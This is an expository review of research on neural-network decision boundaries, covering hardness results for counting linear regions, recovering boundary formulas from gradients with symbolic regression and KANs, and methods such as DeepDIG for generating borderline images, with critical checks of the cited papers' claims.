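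Stargalla and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how hard the counting is. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which most researchers think impossible. #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many settings of the variables make the formula true, and "#P-hard" is defined in the same way for #P.

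For networks with one hidden layer, there is a polynomial-time test for whether the network has more than one region. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof uses the network

f(x) = max(0, w1·x) + … + max(0, wk·x),

whose regions are the cells into which k hyperplanes through the origin cut the space. Counting such cells was already known to be #P-hard.

The same network shows that counting boundary pieces is #P-hard too. If the score gap is f − 1, the boundary is where f equals 1. Stargalla and colleagues choose the units' directions so that all units are on in one cell and therefore all off in the opposite cell, where f is 0. In every other cell, f is positive and grows in proportion to the distance from the origin along any ray, so it equals 1 on exactly one flat piece. The number of pieces is therefore the number of cells minus one.

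Counting the regions is difficult when the hyperplanes are in special positions. For k hyperplanes in general position in n dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, quote a standard formula: the number of regions is the number of ways to choose at most n of the k hyperplanes. Random weights give general position with probability 1, so the regions of a random network with one hidden layer are easy to count. Listing them would still take very long, because a random network with the diamond network's 784 inputs and 1,568 units has more than 10^471 regions, compared with the diamond's 10^236.

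With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard under the last four definitions in the table. (Under the first two it is trivial, because any first-layer unit with a nonzero weight creates a second region.) Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula into a network with one input per variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The network computes max(0, q(x)), and q is positive only near the 0/1 inputs that make the formula true. If there are no such inputs, the output is 0 everywhere and there is one region; otherwise there is more than one.

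In this construction, the function q needs only one hidden layer. If q is the score gap, a boundary exists only when the formula can be true, so deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has any boundary is NP-hard.

Approximate counting is no easier in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues use three hidden layers to place a small bump around each corner that makes the formula true. The bump around a corner z has height max(0, δ − |x1 − z1| − … − |xn − zn|) for a small δ, so it is a copy of the n-input diamond with 2^n sloping faces. A formula that can be true gives at least 2^n + 1 regions, and any other formula gives one. An algorithm that always estimated the number of regions to within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1 would therefore solve SAT. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers.

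All these results are about worst cases. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can count the regions of every network, but trained networks might be easier. Two test images that a trained classifier labels differently are enough to show that it has a boundary. In the networks used in the proofs, one label appears only near a few of 2^n corners, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces such networks. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions.

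### Counts in trained networks

The evidence for fewer regions comes largely from Hanin and Rolnick. The maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but they proved that random weights give far fewer on average. For n inputs and N units, with N at least n, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^n / n!

where T depends on how steep the units' responses are and how widely their constants vary. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. For a deep unit to add many regions, its input has to cross zero many times, and this takes either very steep or very well-coordinated responses in the layers before it. Random weights rarely produce either.

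Training could increase T, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. On planes through the origin and two MNIST digits, the number of regions started near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data. When they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task for which more regions should help, the number rose only by a small factor.

Piwek and colleagues counted the boundary pieces in networks trained to separate two spiral-shaped classes. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units. For a network of this size, Zhang and colleagues' upper bound is 217,156 regions, and N²/2, where N is the number of hidden units, is 1,800. Ordinary training reduced the average number of regions from 2,432 to 1,915 but increased the number of boundary pieces from 90 to 377, so the number of regions is a poor guide to the number of boundary pieces. Adversarial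 training gave 259 pieces and raised the test accuracy from 93.6 to 99.4 per cent.

These counts are all two-dimensional, and the exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's formula is the number of inputs. One of their MNIST networks had three layers of 32 units, or 96 in all. It had roughly 96 regions along a straight line through a digit, and N²/2 gives 4,608 on a plane. In the full 784-dimensional space, the 32 hyperplanes of the first layer alone make 2^32 regions, about 4.3 billion, if they are in general position. When a network has fewer units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^N, the number of all conceivable on/off patterns, which is about 8 × 10^28 for 96 units. Their "surprisingly few" therefore applies to what extra layers add, and image classifiers can still have far too many regions to list.

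It is harder to say how many of those regions the boundary crosses. It crossed about a fifth of them in the spiral networks, but it crosses at least half in the networks that Vallin and colleagues analysed. Piwek and colleagues' program cannot calculate the share for an image classifier, because it becomes impractically slow as the number of inputs and layers grows.

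## Recovering a short formula from a trained classifier

A short formula can closely approximate a boundary with many flat pieces. If a ReLU network learns to separate points inside the unit circle from points outside it, its boundary is a polygon, perhaps with hundreds of sides, but x1² + x2² = 1 describes it almost perfectly. When a short rule produced the training labels, it may therefore be possible to recover that rule from the network. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, tested this with rules chosen in advance, so that the results could be checked against them.

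### Why fitting the output fails

Symbolic regression is the standard way to search for a formula. *Advancing Symbolic Discovery on Unsupervised Data* (2025) defines it as a search for an equation that models a dataset and is built from a fixed list of operators, the input variables and numerical constants. Most programs store each formula as a tree whose nodes are these operators, variables and constants. The formula x1·x1 + 2·x2·x2, for example, has nine nodes. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of these trees, randomly changes and recombines them, and retains those that fit the data best.

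One way to apply this to a classifier is to collect borderline points and look for a formula that is zero at all of them, but many formulas meet that condition. The formula x1 − x1 is zero everywhere, and if h is zero at the borderline points, so are 2h, h³ and h·(1 + x1²).

Another way is to fit the network's output. Suppose the labels depend only on whether some quantity g(x) is above a threshold. Training then gives the network no reason to output g itself, because any score with the right sign will do. Wetzel assumes that the network learns a score gap of the form

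f(x) = φ(g(x)),

where φ is an unknown invertible function. A final sigmoid function turns f into a probability between 0 and 1. A formula for the output would have to describe φ as well as g, and in Wetzel's networks φ results from more than a million weights. Even if g is short, φ probably isn't.

### Why the gradients are parallel

The chain rule of calculus offers a way around φ. It gives

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x),

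where ∇ stands for the gradient and φ′ for the slope of φ. At any given x, φ′(g(x)) is a single number, so it can change the length of the gradient but not the line along which it points. If φ is increasing, dividing both gradients by their lengths makes them identical, and φ disappears.

If g = x1² + 2x2² and f = φ(g) = g³ − 1, then at the point (0.6, 0.5) the gradient of g is (1.2, 2) and the gradient of f is about (2.66, 4.44). Both become about (0.51, 0.86) when scaled to length 1. At a borderline point, the scaled gradient is normal to the boundary. Where φ has zero slope, as z³ does at z = 0, the gradient of f is zero and gives no direction.

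Recovering g also requires the converse, that f is a function of g if their gradients are parallel everywhere. Wetzel states a proof for any bounded, closed region without holes, but the proof also needs the points with the same value of g to form a single connected set. This fails for g = x1² − x2², because the curve g = 1 has a left and a right branch. Suppose f equals g + g² in the right-hand region where x1 is greater than |x2|, and equals g everywhere else. The gradients of f and g are still parallel at every point, but the curve f = 1 follows g = 1 on the left and g = 0.62 (approximately) on the right. A gradient search could therefore return g with zero error even though no single threshold on g reproduces the curve.

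### The procedure

1. Train a network on the two classes. Wetzel used two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.
2. Remove the final sigmoid, which is nearly flat for confident predictions and so makes their gradients tiny.
3. Keep only the points to which the full network assigns a probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999.
4. Compute the gradient of f at each of these points and scale it to length 1.
5. Search for a formula whose own scaled gradients match. Wetzel used the program PySR with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, the exponential function and constants, and allowed up to 30 nodes.

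The units are ELUs, which return z for positive z and exp(z) − 1 otherwise. A ReLU network would be a poor choice because its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the edges. Wetzel found that such units caused errors in the gradients.

The probability limits in step 3 allow score gaps between −9.2 and 9.2, so many of the points can lie well away from the boundary. For each point, the search measures the squared distance between the two scaled gradients, which is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It returns the best formula it found at each length.

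Taking the gradient removes constants, so the search cannot recover the threshold, but fitting that one number afterwards is easy. The method also cannot work with a single input variable, because every scaled gradient is then 1 or −1.

### Six known rules

For each of the first six experiments, Wetzel sampled 10,000 points, labelled them with a known formula and added 1 per cent noise. The last column of the table shows the result of searching directly on the labels, without a network.

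| Experiment | Inputs | True boundary | Formula from the gradients | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x1² + 2x2² = 1 | x1² + 2x2² | found |
| 2 | 2 | x1² + 3x1x2 + 2x2² = 5 | −0.712x1 + x2 (as printed) | failed |
| 3 | 3 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) = 1 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) | found |
| 4 | 3 | exp(x1 − x2) − πx3 = 1 | exp(x1 − x2) − 3.125x3 (rescaled) | found |
| 5 | 3 | x1·exp(−(x2² + x3²)/2) = 1/5 | x1·exp(−0.479(x2² + x3²)) | failed |
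| 6 | 6 | x1x2 / ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) = 1 | x1x2 − ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) | failed |

Wetzel counts four exact recoveries and two very good approximations. In experiments 1, 3, 4 and 5 the form is right and the constants are close. (For experiment 4, Wetzel divides the search result by 0.32 and then squares it, but the division alone gives the formula in the table.)

These formulas are the entries on each list that came closest to g, so someone who did not know g could not have picked them this way. Wetzel observes that the right entry is usually the one where the error drops most steeply as the formulas get longer. In experiment 5, however, the error barely changed around the right formula, so nothing distinguished it from the entries nearby.

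### One boundary, two equations

Wetzel describes experiment 6 as a failure to learn the division, and suggests that the search used the approximation 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x and dropped the constants. But the resulting formula describes the boundary exactly. Let D = (x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)², which is positive except where x3 = x4 and x5 = x6. Where D is positive, multiplying both sides of x1x2/D > 1 by D gives x1x2 > D, or x1x2 − D > 0, so the two formulas assign the same label. For example, if x1x2 = 6 and D = 5, the ratio is 1.2 and the difference is 1. If D is 8 instead, the ratio is 0.75 and the difference is −2.

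The gradient of the ratio points along ∇(x1x2) − (x1x2/D)·∇D, and the gradient of the difference is ∇(x1x2) − ∇D. These directions generally agree only on the boundary, where the ratio is 1. Since the search also used points far from the boundary, its result may mean that the network's score was closer to the difference than to the ratio. Either score fits the labels, and a network would have trouble reproducing a ratio that grows without limit as D approaches zero.

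Many equations describe the same boundary. If the boundary is g = c, then (g − c)·h = 0 gives the same boundary and the same labels for any positive function h. The gradient of (g − c)·h is parallel to that of g on the boundary, but usually not elsewhere. A network can therefore fit the labels without learning a function of g alone, so f = φ(g) is an assumption about how networks behave away from the boundary. The assumption held well in experiment 1, where f rose almost linearly with g. Wetzel calls it a central open question why a neuron would still encode g far from the boundary, where inputs already classified correctly contribute little to training.

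### A hyperbola that became a line

In Experiment 2, the search fails to recover the true function, which factors into (x1 + x2)(x1 + 2x2), so its boundary is a hyperbola with two branches. Wetzel divides the search result, −0.712x1 + x2, by 0.712, squares it, and calls the result, x1² + 2.81x1x2 + 1.97x2², a very good approximation to the true function. But squaring −x1 + 1.404x2 gives a cross term of −2.81x1x2, not +2.81x1x2.

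The minus sign in the search result is probably a misprint. The true gradient is (2x1 + 3x2, 3x1 + 4x2), which is (5, 7) at the point (1, 1). The gradient of 0.712x1 + x2 points in almost exactly the same direction. A minus sign would give the two components opposite signs, but both components of the true gradient are positive whenever x1 and x2 are positive.

Correcting the sign still leaves the wrong shape, because the equation (x1 + 1.404x2)² = 5 describes two parallel lines, and no other threshold turns them into a hyperbola. Squaring is also not invertible if x1 + 1.404x2 takes both positive and negative values, so the theory does not allow it in that case. If the expression is always positive on the data, squaring is valid but does not help, because the boundary is a single straight line with or without it.

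The approximation looks good because this hyperbola is nearly straight. In suitably rotated coordinates u and v, the true function is about 3.08u² − 0.08v², and the recovered square has only the first term. One branch of the true boundary moves only from u = 1.27 at v = 0 to u = 2.06 at v = 10. Judged by their boundaries, five of the six recovered formulas therefore have the right form, with experiment 2 the exception.

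### Formulas that fit the labels

In the direct search, which Wetzel calls symbolic classification, PySR used the same operators and the same limit of 30 nodes, with a hinge loss that penalises a formula at every point where its value has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. It found the exact boundary in experiments 1, 3 and 4 and nothing meaningful in the others. In experiment 6 it missed x1x2 − D, which needs only 19 nodes and so was within the limit.

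Wetzel suggests several reasons why the network helped. A network learns better than a genetic search and smooths out noise in the labels. Its gradients guide the search at every point, while the labels guide it only at points that a candidate formula misclassifies. A search run directly on the labels also has to use some of its formula's nodes to express the threshold.

Experiment 7 shows a different problem with fitting labels. Wetzel gave the network two features, either of which was enough to classify the data. A formula that uses only one of them can reproduce the labels, but the gradients showed that the network had learned a combination of both.

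Suppose x1 and x2 have the same sign at every training point, and the label is that sign. The rules x1 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 0 then both classify the training data perfectly. If the network uses the sum, its gradient, scaled to unit length, is (0.71, 0.71), while the gradient of the shorter rule is (1, 0). The network and the shorter rule give different labels at the new input (1, −2). They disagree only when x1 and x2 have different signs, which never happens in the training data.

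*Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (2025) fits a formula to the labels that a network assigns. The network recognises monotone matrices, whose inverses have no negative entries. From 73 features of each matrix, and with a limit of ten nodes, PySR produced

0.9720 + 0.0331 / (1.5541 − |c0|),

where |c0| is the size of the determinant. A positive value stands for "monotone", and the paper simplifies this to the rule that |c0| must be below about 1.59. But the printed formula is negative only between about 1.554 and 1.588. Above that it is positive again, so it labels every matrix outside this narrow strip as monotone.

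### When the true formula is longer

Wetzel's six formulas are all short. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, tested direct symbolic regression on a family of boundaries with progressively longer formulas. The task is to predict from a polynomial's coefficients how many real roots it has. This number changes only where two roots merge, which is where the polynomial's discriminant is zero. The discriminant has 2 terms for a quadratic (b² − 4ac), 5 for a cubic, 16 for a quartic and 59 for a quintic.

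PySR averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on quadratics and found the discriminant rule in two of five trials. On cubics it reached 94.4 per cent, but with a complicated substitute for the discriminant. Its accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent on quartics and 53.5 per cent on quintics, although a larger search budget might have helped. Neural networks reached 84.3 per cent on quintics, averaged over the classes. The quintic boundary has an exact equation, but it is too long for this kind of search to find. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub attribute the lack of a clean quintic boundary to the Abel–Ruffini theorem, but that theorem is about the roots, and rules out a general formula for them that uses only arithmetic and radicals.

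A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, improved from 59.9 to 84.2 per cent when the researchers supplied a feature that counts how often the polynomial's value changes sign from one turning point to the next. The tree's rule is short but not exact. It assigns five real roots to any quintic with two or more such changes, but a quintic with exactly two has three.

Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the gradient method to single neurons in Siamese networks, which learn whether inputs belong together. In twelve experiments with up to 16 inputs, the search returned formulas that matched the known ones, apart from a few approximations and simplifications. The 16-input formula, the trace of a 4 × 4 matrix, is the sum of only four of the inputs. Some networks at first learned a polynomial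 that was accurate only over the sampled range, so Patel and Wetzel had to sample a wider range to get the intended formula.

### Networks built to be read as formulas

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are meant to make the formula easier to extract. An ordinary network has a number on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function at each unit. In a KAN, each connection has a learned function of one variable, and the units only add their inputs. After training, a user replaces each learned function with a similar standard one, such as a sine or a square, and the network becomes a formula.

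*KAN* (2024) includes two classification tests in which physicists already knew the boundary formula. The task is to tell whether a quantum state is spread out or confined to a small area. In the first test, the true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the state's energy and α and λ are settings of the physical model. The extracted boundary was

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

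with an accuracy of 99.0 per cent. Dividing by 21.06 gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 plus four smaller terms, so the true structure is recognisable. The boundary is still in the wrong place in parts. Where E and α are both 0, it is at λ = 1.21 instead of λ = 1.

In the second test, the true boundary is E + exp(p) − λ·cosh(p) = 0, where p is another setting, and it classifies 98.6 per cent of the states correctly. Automatic extraction gave a nested formula of sines, arctangents and exponentials that is almost as accurate, at 97.1 per cent, but looks nothing like the true equation. Constraining the KAN to use cosh for p gave a simpler formula, which still had extra squared terms and was 96.6 per cent accurate.

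Later work confirms that extracting a formula from a KAN is delicate. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports that small changes in a KAN's starting weights or training can change which standard function fits a connection best. It proposes choosing each function by its effect on the whole network's error, which is more stable but slower. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), formulas extracted from KANs had complexity scores of about 100 to 890, much higher than the scores of formulas from other methods. *A Genetic Algorithm-Based Approach for Automated Optimization of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) tests KANs on several benchmark classification tasks but shows formula extraction on only two simple datasets.

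A KAN can also classify well without yielding a formula. Dai, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension*, trained one on four physical quantities to distinguish quantum states under very weak disorder from those under very strong disorder. It was more than 99.9 per cent accurate and placed the boundary at a disorder strength of about 2.8. KANs trained on one quantity at a time put the boundary in different places. The accuracy doesn't show which boundary is right, because all the test states came from the two extremes. Dai and colleagues report how important each connection is in the four-quantity network, but they don't give an equation for it.

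*ECSEL* (2026) trains a short equation as the classifier, so no formula has to be extracted afterward. The equation is a signomial, a sum of terms in which variables are raised to learned powers and multiplied together. The decision boundary can be read directly from the equation, but it is not the boundary of an existing network.

### Why this does not reach image classifiers

The closest anyone has come to doing this for images is in physics. Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, classified experimental snapshots of up to 64 atoms on a grid, where each atom is in one of two states, written as 1 and −1. Their network has parallel branches with filters of different shapes, and training suppresses unneeded branches. Each remaining branch corresponds to averages over the grid, such as the average product of two neighbouring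 atoms' values. The researchers could then write the decision boundary as a formula in a few of these averages.

The averages work because the physics is much the same across the grid, and because physicists already use such quantities to describe these materials. There is no comparable list of quantities for photographs. Wetzel's search would fail on raw pixels because of size alone, since a tree of 30 nodes has room for at most 15 variables and an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Even a formula with an obvious pattern, such as the 784-input diamond |x1| + … + |x784| = 1, would need more than 2,000 nodes.

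Wetzel's theory also fits images badly because it requires data that fill a region without holes, and Wetzel notes that image datasets may not. The method is also limited to one neuron at a time, so it cannot capture information spread across several.

Even a larger search can succeed only if a short formula exists. In Wetzel's experiments, one existed by construction. *SymTorch* (2026), which presents software for replacing parts of networks with formulas, points out that symbolic regression on observed data assumes a short equation exists in the observed coordinates, and that this assumption frequently fails. Pixels are especially unpromising coordinates, because moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change thousands of input numbers without changing the correct label. A formula in pixels would therefore have to cover every position the cat could be in.

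## Generating borderline images between two classes

Researchers have no short formula for a photograph classifier's boundary, so they rely on borderline images, which are most informative if they resemble pictures the network might receive in practice. In 2019, Karimi and colleagues introduced DeepDIG (Deep Decision boundary Instance Generation), which tries to generate such images between two chosen classes. It improves on a simpler method that searches the straight line between two real images.

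### Searching the line between two images

In *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, Shuyue Guan and Murray Loew take a training image a from one class and a training image b from the other. The points on the line between them are

x = λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1.

They try values of λ in steps of 1/256 and keep the image for which the network's output is closest to 0.5. Bisection would reach the same precision in eight steps.

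Like the points on a SplineCam slice, x is a weighted mixture of real images, and the examples Guan and Loew print look like a cat photo and a dog photo laid over each other. Guan and Loew consider mixing images a good way to sample the part of the boundary close to the data. But the middle of the line between two images can be far from both, and cameras don't produce such overlays, so the boundary there may matter little for real cats and dogs.

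Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also followed a network's output along lines between images. They spaced their points according to the network's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output changes per unit of distance. With small enough spacing, the output is practically linear between neighbouring points. Among test images of ships that the network classified correctly, 89 per cent of the lines between two ships stayed inside the ship region. The ship with the fewest such lines had them to 220 others, and a chain of these lines connected every pair of ships.

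The chains show only that all these ships lie in one connected region. This is weaker than Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's conclusion that the ship region is star-shaped, which requires at least one point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside it.

To find points on the decision boundary itself, which they call flip points, they used a search that needs no second image. It starts at an image and minimises the distance to a flip point. Because such a search can get stuck at a point that is only locally the nearest, they ran several solvers. These almost always agreed, though in fewer than 5 per cent of cases some found a closer point than others. Their earlier paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), describes another safeguard, which is to alter the network so that the image is itself a flip point, then change the network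 back in stages, starting each new search from the last flip point found.

The boundary between ships and planes is curved. If it were flat, a line between two flip points would lie entirely in it, and both probabilities would stay at 0.5. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's plots, the probabilities moved well away from 0.5, sometimes in both directions on the same line.

A nearest flip point usually looks like the original image slightly altered, and a line crossing looks like an overlay. Neither method is designed to produce a natural-looking picture that combines features of both classes.

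### A complexity score from line crossings

Guan and Loew collected line crossings to test whether networks with simpler boundaries are more accurate on new data. They measured simplicity with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points spreads out most and assigns each direction an eigenvalue, a measure of the spread along it. Let p1, …, pn be the eigenvalues divided by their sum. The decision boundary complexity score is then

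DBC = −(p1 log p1 + … + pn log pn) / log n.

The score is 0 if all the points lie along one direction and 1 if they spread equally in all n directions. A circle in two dimensions therefore scores 1 whether its edge is smooth or jagged, so Guan and Loew also calculated the score for small patches of the boundary. For each patch, they picked an image a from one class and an image b from the other, found the nearest neighbours of b, and searched the lines from a to b and from a to each neighbour.

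| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Mean score per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 30 measurements | three layers of 20 units, with dropout | 97.0% | 0.087 |
| Breast cancer, 30 measurements | one layer of 1,000 units | 92.1% | 0.113 |
| Cat and dog photos | three convolutional layers, one fully connected | 73.0% | 0.850 |
| Cat and dog photos | one convolutional layer, three fully connected | 62.6% | 0.877 |
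| Cat and dog photos | one fully connected layer | 58.3% | 0.887 |

On both datasets, the more accurate network had the lower score, but the comparison covers only five networks, which differ in architecture as well as in their boundaries. Guan and Loew report p-values of about zero from tests comparing thousands of patches from these networks. The tests show that these networks' scores differ, but they can't show that other networks would follow the same pattern.

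A more basic problem is that the score measures how the points spread out, not how much the boundary bends. In three dimensions, points spread evenly over a perfectly flat boundary have shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the score is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. Points along a narrow, gently curved ribbon might have shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives only 0.36. In 30 dimensions, the flat boundary could score as much as 0.99, far above either breast cancer network. Guan and Loew call a low score a necessary but insufficient condition for a simple boundary, but a flat boundary is simple and can score high, so a low score isn't necessary.

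The cat and dog scores also don't fit the printed formula. Each photo has 67,500 numbers, but each patch in the table has only 16 points, so at most 16 of the eigenvalues can be above zero. With n = 67,500, the score could not exceed log 16 / log 67,500, or about 0.25. Guan and Loew presumably divided by the logarithm of a much smaller number, such as the number of points. If so, the scores of 0.85 to 0.89 are close to the maximum for all three networks.

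### DeepDIG's three steps

DeepDIG starts from one real image and creates both ends of the line with autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their inputs. It generates borderline images between a class s and a class t as follows.

1. It trains a first autoencoder, A1, on real images x of class s. The output x′ = A1(x) should look like x, but the classifier should label it t. The loss is

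   L1 = d(x, A1(x)) + α1·c_t(A1(x)),

   where d measures how much the output differs from the input, and c_t is a penalty for outputs that the classifier doesn't assign to class t.

2. It trains a second autoencoder, A2, on the outputs x′ of the first. The new output x″ = A2(x′) should look like x′, but the classifier should label it s again. The loss is

   L2 = d(x′, A2(x′)) + α2·c_s(A2(x′)).

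3. It runs a bisection between x′, which has the label t, and x″, which has the label s. The search stops when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001.

The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout. α1 and α2 set how much changing the label counts relative to making a faithful copy. The first step produces x′, an adversarial example for x, and the second produces x″, an adversarial example for x′.

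Bisection between x and x′ is also possible, since x has the label s, but it would blend a real photograph with a reconstruction, which is often blurrier. Bisection between x′ and x″ avoids this mismatch because both are reconstructions. A mixture of them is still an overlay, but the two pictures are so similar that a viewer sees only one.

### What the tolerance means

With two classes, the softmax function gives

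p_s − p_t = tanh(F/2),

where F is the score gap. For small F this is almost exactly F/2, so a difference of less than 0.0001 in probability means a score gap of less than 0.0002. That is much stricter than the line search with 256 steps. If F falls steadily from 10 to −10 along a line, each of the 256 steps changes it by 0.078, and the closest point can still have a gap of 0.039, nearly 200 times DeepDIG's limit.

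With more classes, the right-hand side becomes (p_s + p_t)·tanh(F/2). If the other classes together have half the probability, the tolerance allows a gap of 0.0004. If s and t together have a probability below 0.0001, any gap is within the tolerance, even deep inside a third class's region. This is one reason DeepDIG has to reject midpoints that the network assigns to a third class.

The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the length of F's gradient. A gap of 0.0002 therefore means a distance of about 0.0002 if the gradient has length 1, and about 0.02 if it has length 0.01.

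The tolerance is so small that an image may no longer meet it after being saved. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the rounding error is typically about 0.001 per pixel. If these errors are independent and the gradient has length 1, they change F by about 0.001, roughly five times the permitted gap. The saved image looks identical but can end up on either side of the boundary.

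### How often the search succeeded

Karimi and colleagues used networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to compare DeepDIG with two baselines that searched along lines between real images. DeepDIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, was 70.60 per cent, compared with 12.06 and 13.62 per cent for the baselines.

The most likely reason for the gap is interference from other classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the network can easily classify a blend of a ship and a horse as a truck, which makes the search fail. The two ends of DeepDIG's line are much more alike, so the line is shorter and less likely to pass through another class's region. Guan and Loew didn't have this problem because their networks had only two classes.

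The success rate can be high even when the points cover little of the boundary. Suppose the first autoencoder returned the same picture for every input. The second would then return a single picture too, and the bisection would find the same borderline point each time. If that point met the tolerance, the success rate would be 100 per cent, but the collection would cover only one spot on the boundary.

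Like other crossings, these points give only an upper limit on an image's distance to the boundary. *The Missing Margin* (2023) notes that DeepDIG does not specifically search for the nearest point on the boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) says the line search is unlikely to estimate the distance accurately.

DeepDIG also requires much more computation as the number of classes grows. *U-Deepdig* (2022), which proposes a more scalable version, points out that the original handles two classes at a time and that their order matters, so going from cats to dogs requires different autoencoders from going from dogs to cats. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, which take 180 autoencoders. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would take almost two million.

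### Measuring complexity with the generated images

Karimi and colleagues then used the borderline images to compare how complex different networks' boundaries are. Of their three measures, IDC applies to the input space, and EDC1 and EDC2 apply to the embedding space. A later version of the work, Karimi and Derr's *Decision Boundaries of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), again combines the generator with a set of measures based on its images.

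To calculate EDC2, one trains a linear classifier on the real images of the two classes and measures its accuracy on the borderline images. High accuracy would seem to indicate a simple boundary, because a linear classifier can reproduce a flat boundary well. Thomas Walker, who re-created DeepDIG and described the results on a personal website, instead interprets a higher value as a sign of a more complex boundary. The 2019 paper doesn't resolve the disagreement, because its definition of the measure conflicts with its interpretation of the results.

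Whether high or low, a linear classifier's accuracy on points so close to a boundary reveals little about the boundary's shape. For example, a network might separate two classes exactly at x1 = 0, the simplest kind of boundary, with half the borderline points at x1 = 0.0001 and half at x1 = −0.0001. A linear classifier trained on the real data might put its own boundary at x1 = 0.01. That difference hardly affects the real data, but all the borderline points are now on the same side, so the classifier's accuracy on them is 50 per cent. One would also expect accuracy near 50 per cent for a very complicated boundary. Accuracy could be well above that if each borderline image kept the label of the picture it came from and still resembled that picture, but it would then measure the resemblance.

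If the embedding feeds directly into the linear last layer, the boundary between two classes is a hyperplane in the embedding space, as it is between two tokens in a language model. A measure of complexity can then show only how the images are arranged around that hyperplane.

In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) plotted the embeddings of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs from a VGG19 classifier in the two directions of greatest variance. The boundary in the plot was almost straight at the end of training. It was blurry and irregular in versions of the network saved shortly before, at around 99.5 per cent training accuracy, even though the last layer was linear in those versions too. To colour each position in the plot, Yao averaged the embeddings of the nearest training images and passed the result through the last layer. The irregular patches therefore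 show where cats and dogs still overlapped in the two plotted directions before further training separated them.

### Parameter count and complexity

Karimi and colleagues attributed the result for GoogleNet, one of their CIFAR-10 networks, to its number of parameters. Their table lists more parameters for ResNet than for GoogleNet, so this explanation can't be right as it stands. Two networks with different architectures would also be too few to separate the effect of parameter count from that of other differences between them.

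Somepalli and colleagues (2022) later varied the size of a single architecture in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice* and found that complexity did not increase steadily with size. Very narrow and very wide networks both had relatively few decision regions. The boundary broke up into many small regions at intermediate widths, near the size at which networks can just fit all their training data.

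Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, confirmed this pattern and measured how well such counts predict accuracy. They took three training images of the same class, laid a plane through them, recorded the network's label at 2,500 evenly spaced points, and counted the connected regions. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images per network. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random, the count rose and then fell as the networks got wider, closely following the test error.

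They then tested the count on a public benchmark in which a measure has to rank trained networks by the gap between their training and test performance. On the held-out tasks, the count scored 17.01 on average, where higher is better. The share of the plane that the network assigned to some class other than that of the three images did better, at 25.94. A measure based on the distance from images to the boundary reached 27.26. The size of the stray regions was therefore more informative than their number. (A grid of 2,500 points also misses many regions that are smaller than its spacing, which affects the count more than the area.)

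These measurements use labels across a whole plane, so they need no borderline points. They can detect a small island of another class that a search between two classes would miss. But they share a weakness with the line search, because every point on the plane is a mixture of three photographs.

### When the points bunch together

Walker's re-creation is useful because it used simple datasets on which the boundary was visible. For some of them, DeepDIG found points along the boundary as intended. But the results were sensitive to α1 and α2, and Walker found it hard to choose good values. If they are too low, the autoencoders copy their inputs so closely that the label never changes, and the bisection has no two classes to search between. If they are too high, the outputs move away from the original data and the borderline points cluster together.

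Bunched points make a boundary look simpler than it is. If the true boundary is a circle with a radius of 1, points spread all the way around it reveal the shape. Points on a 10-degree arc are almost in a straight line, because the arc is 0.174 long and bulges by only 0.004. A measure that uses only these points would show a nearly flat boundary, and more points on the same arc wouldn't help.

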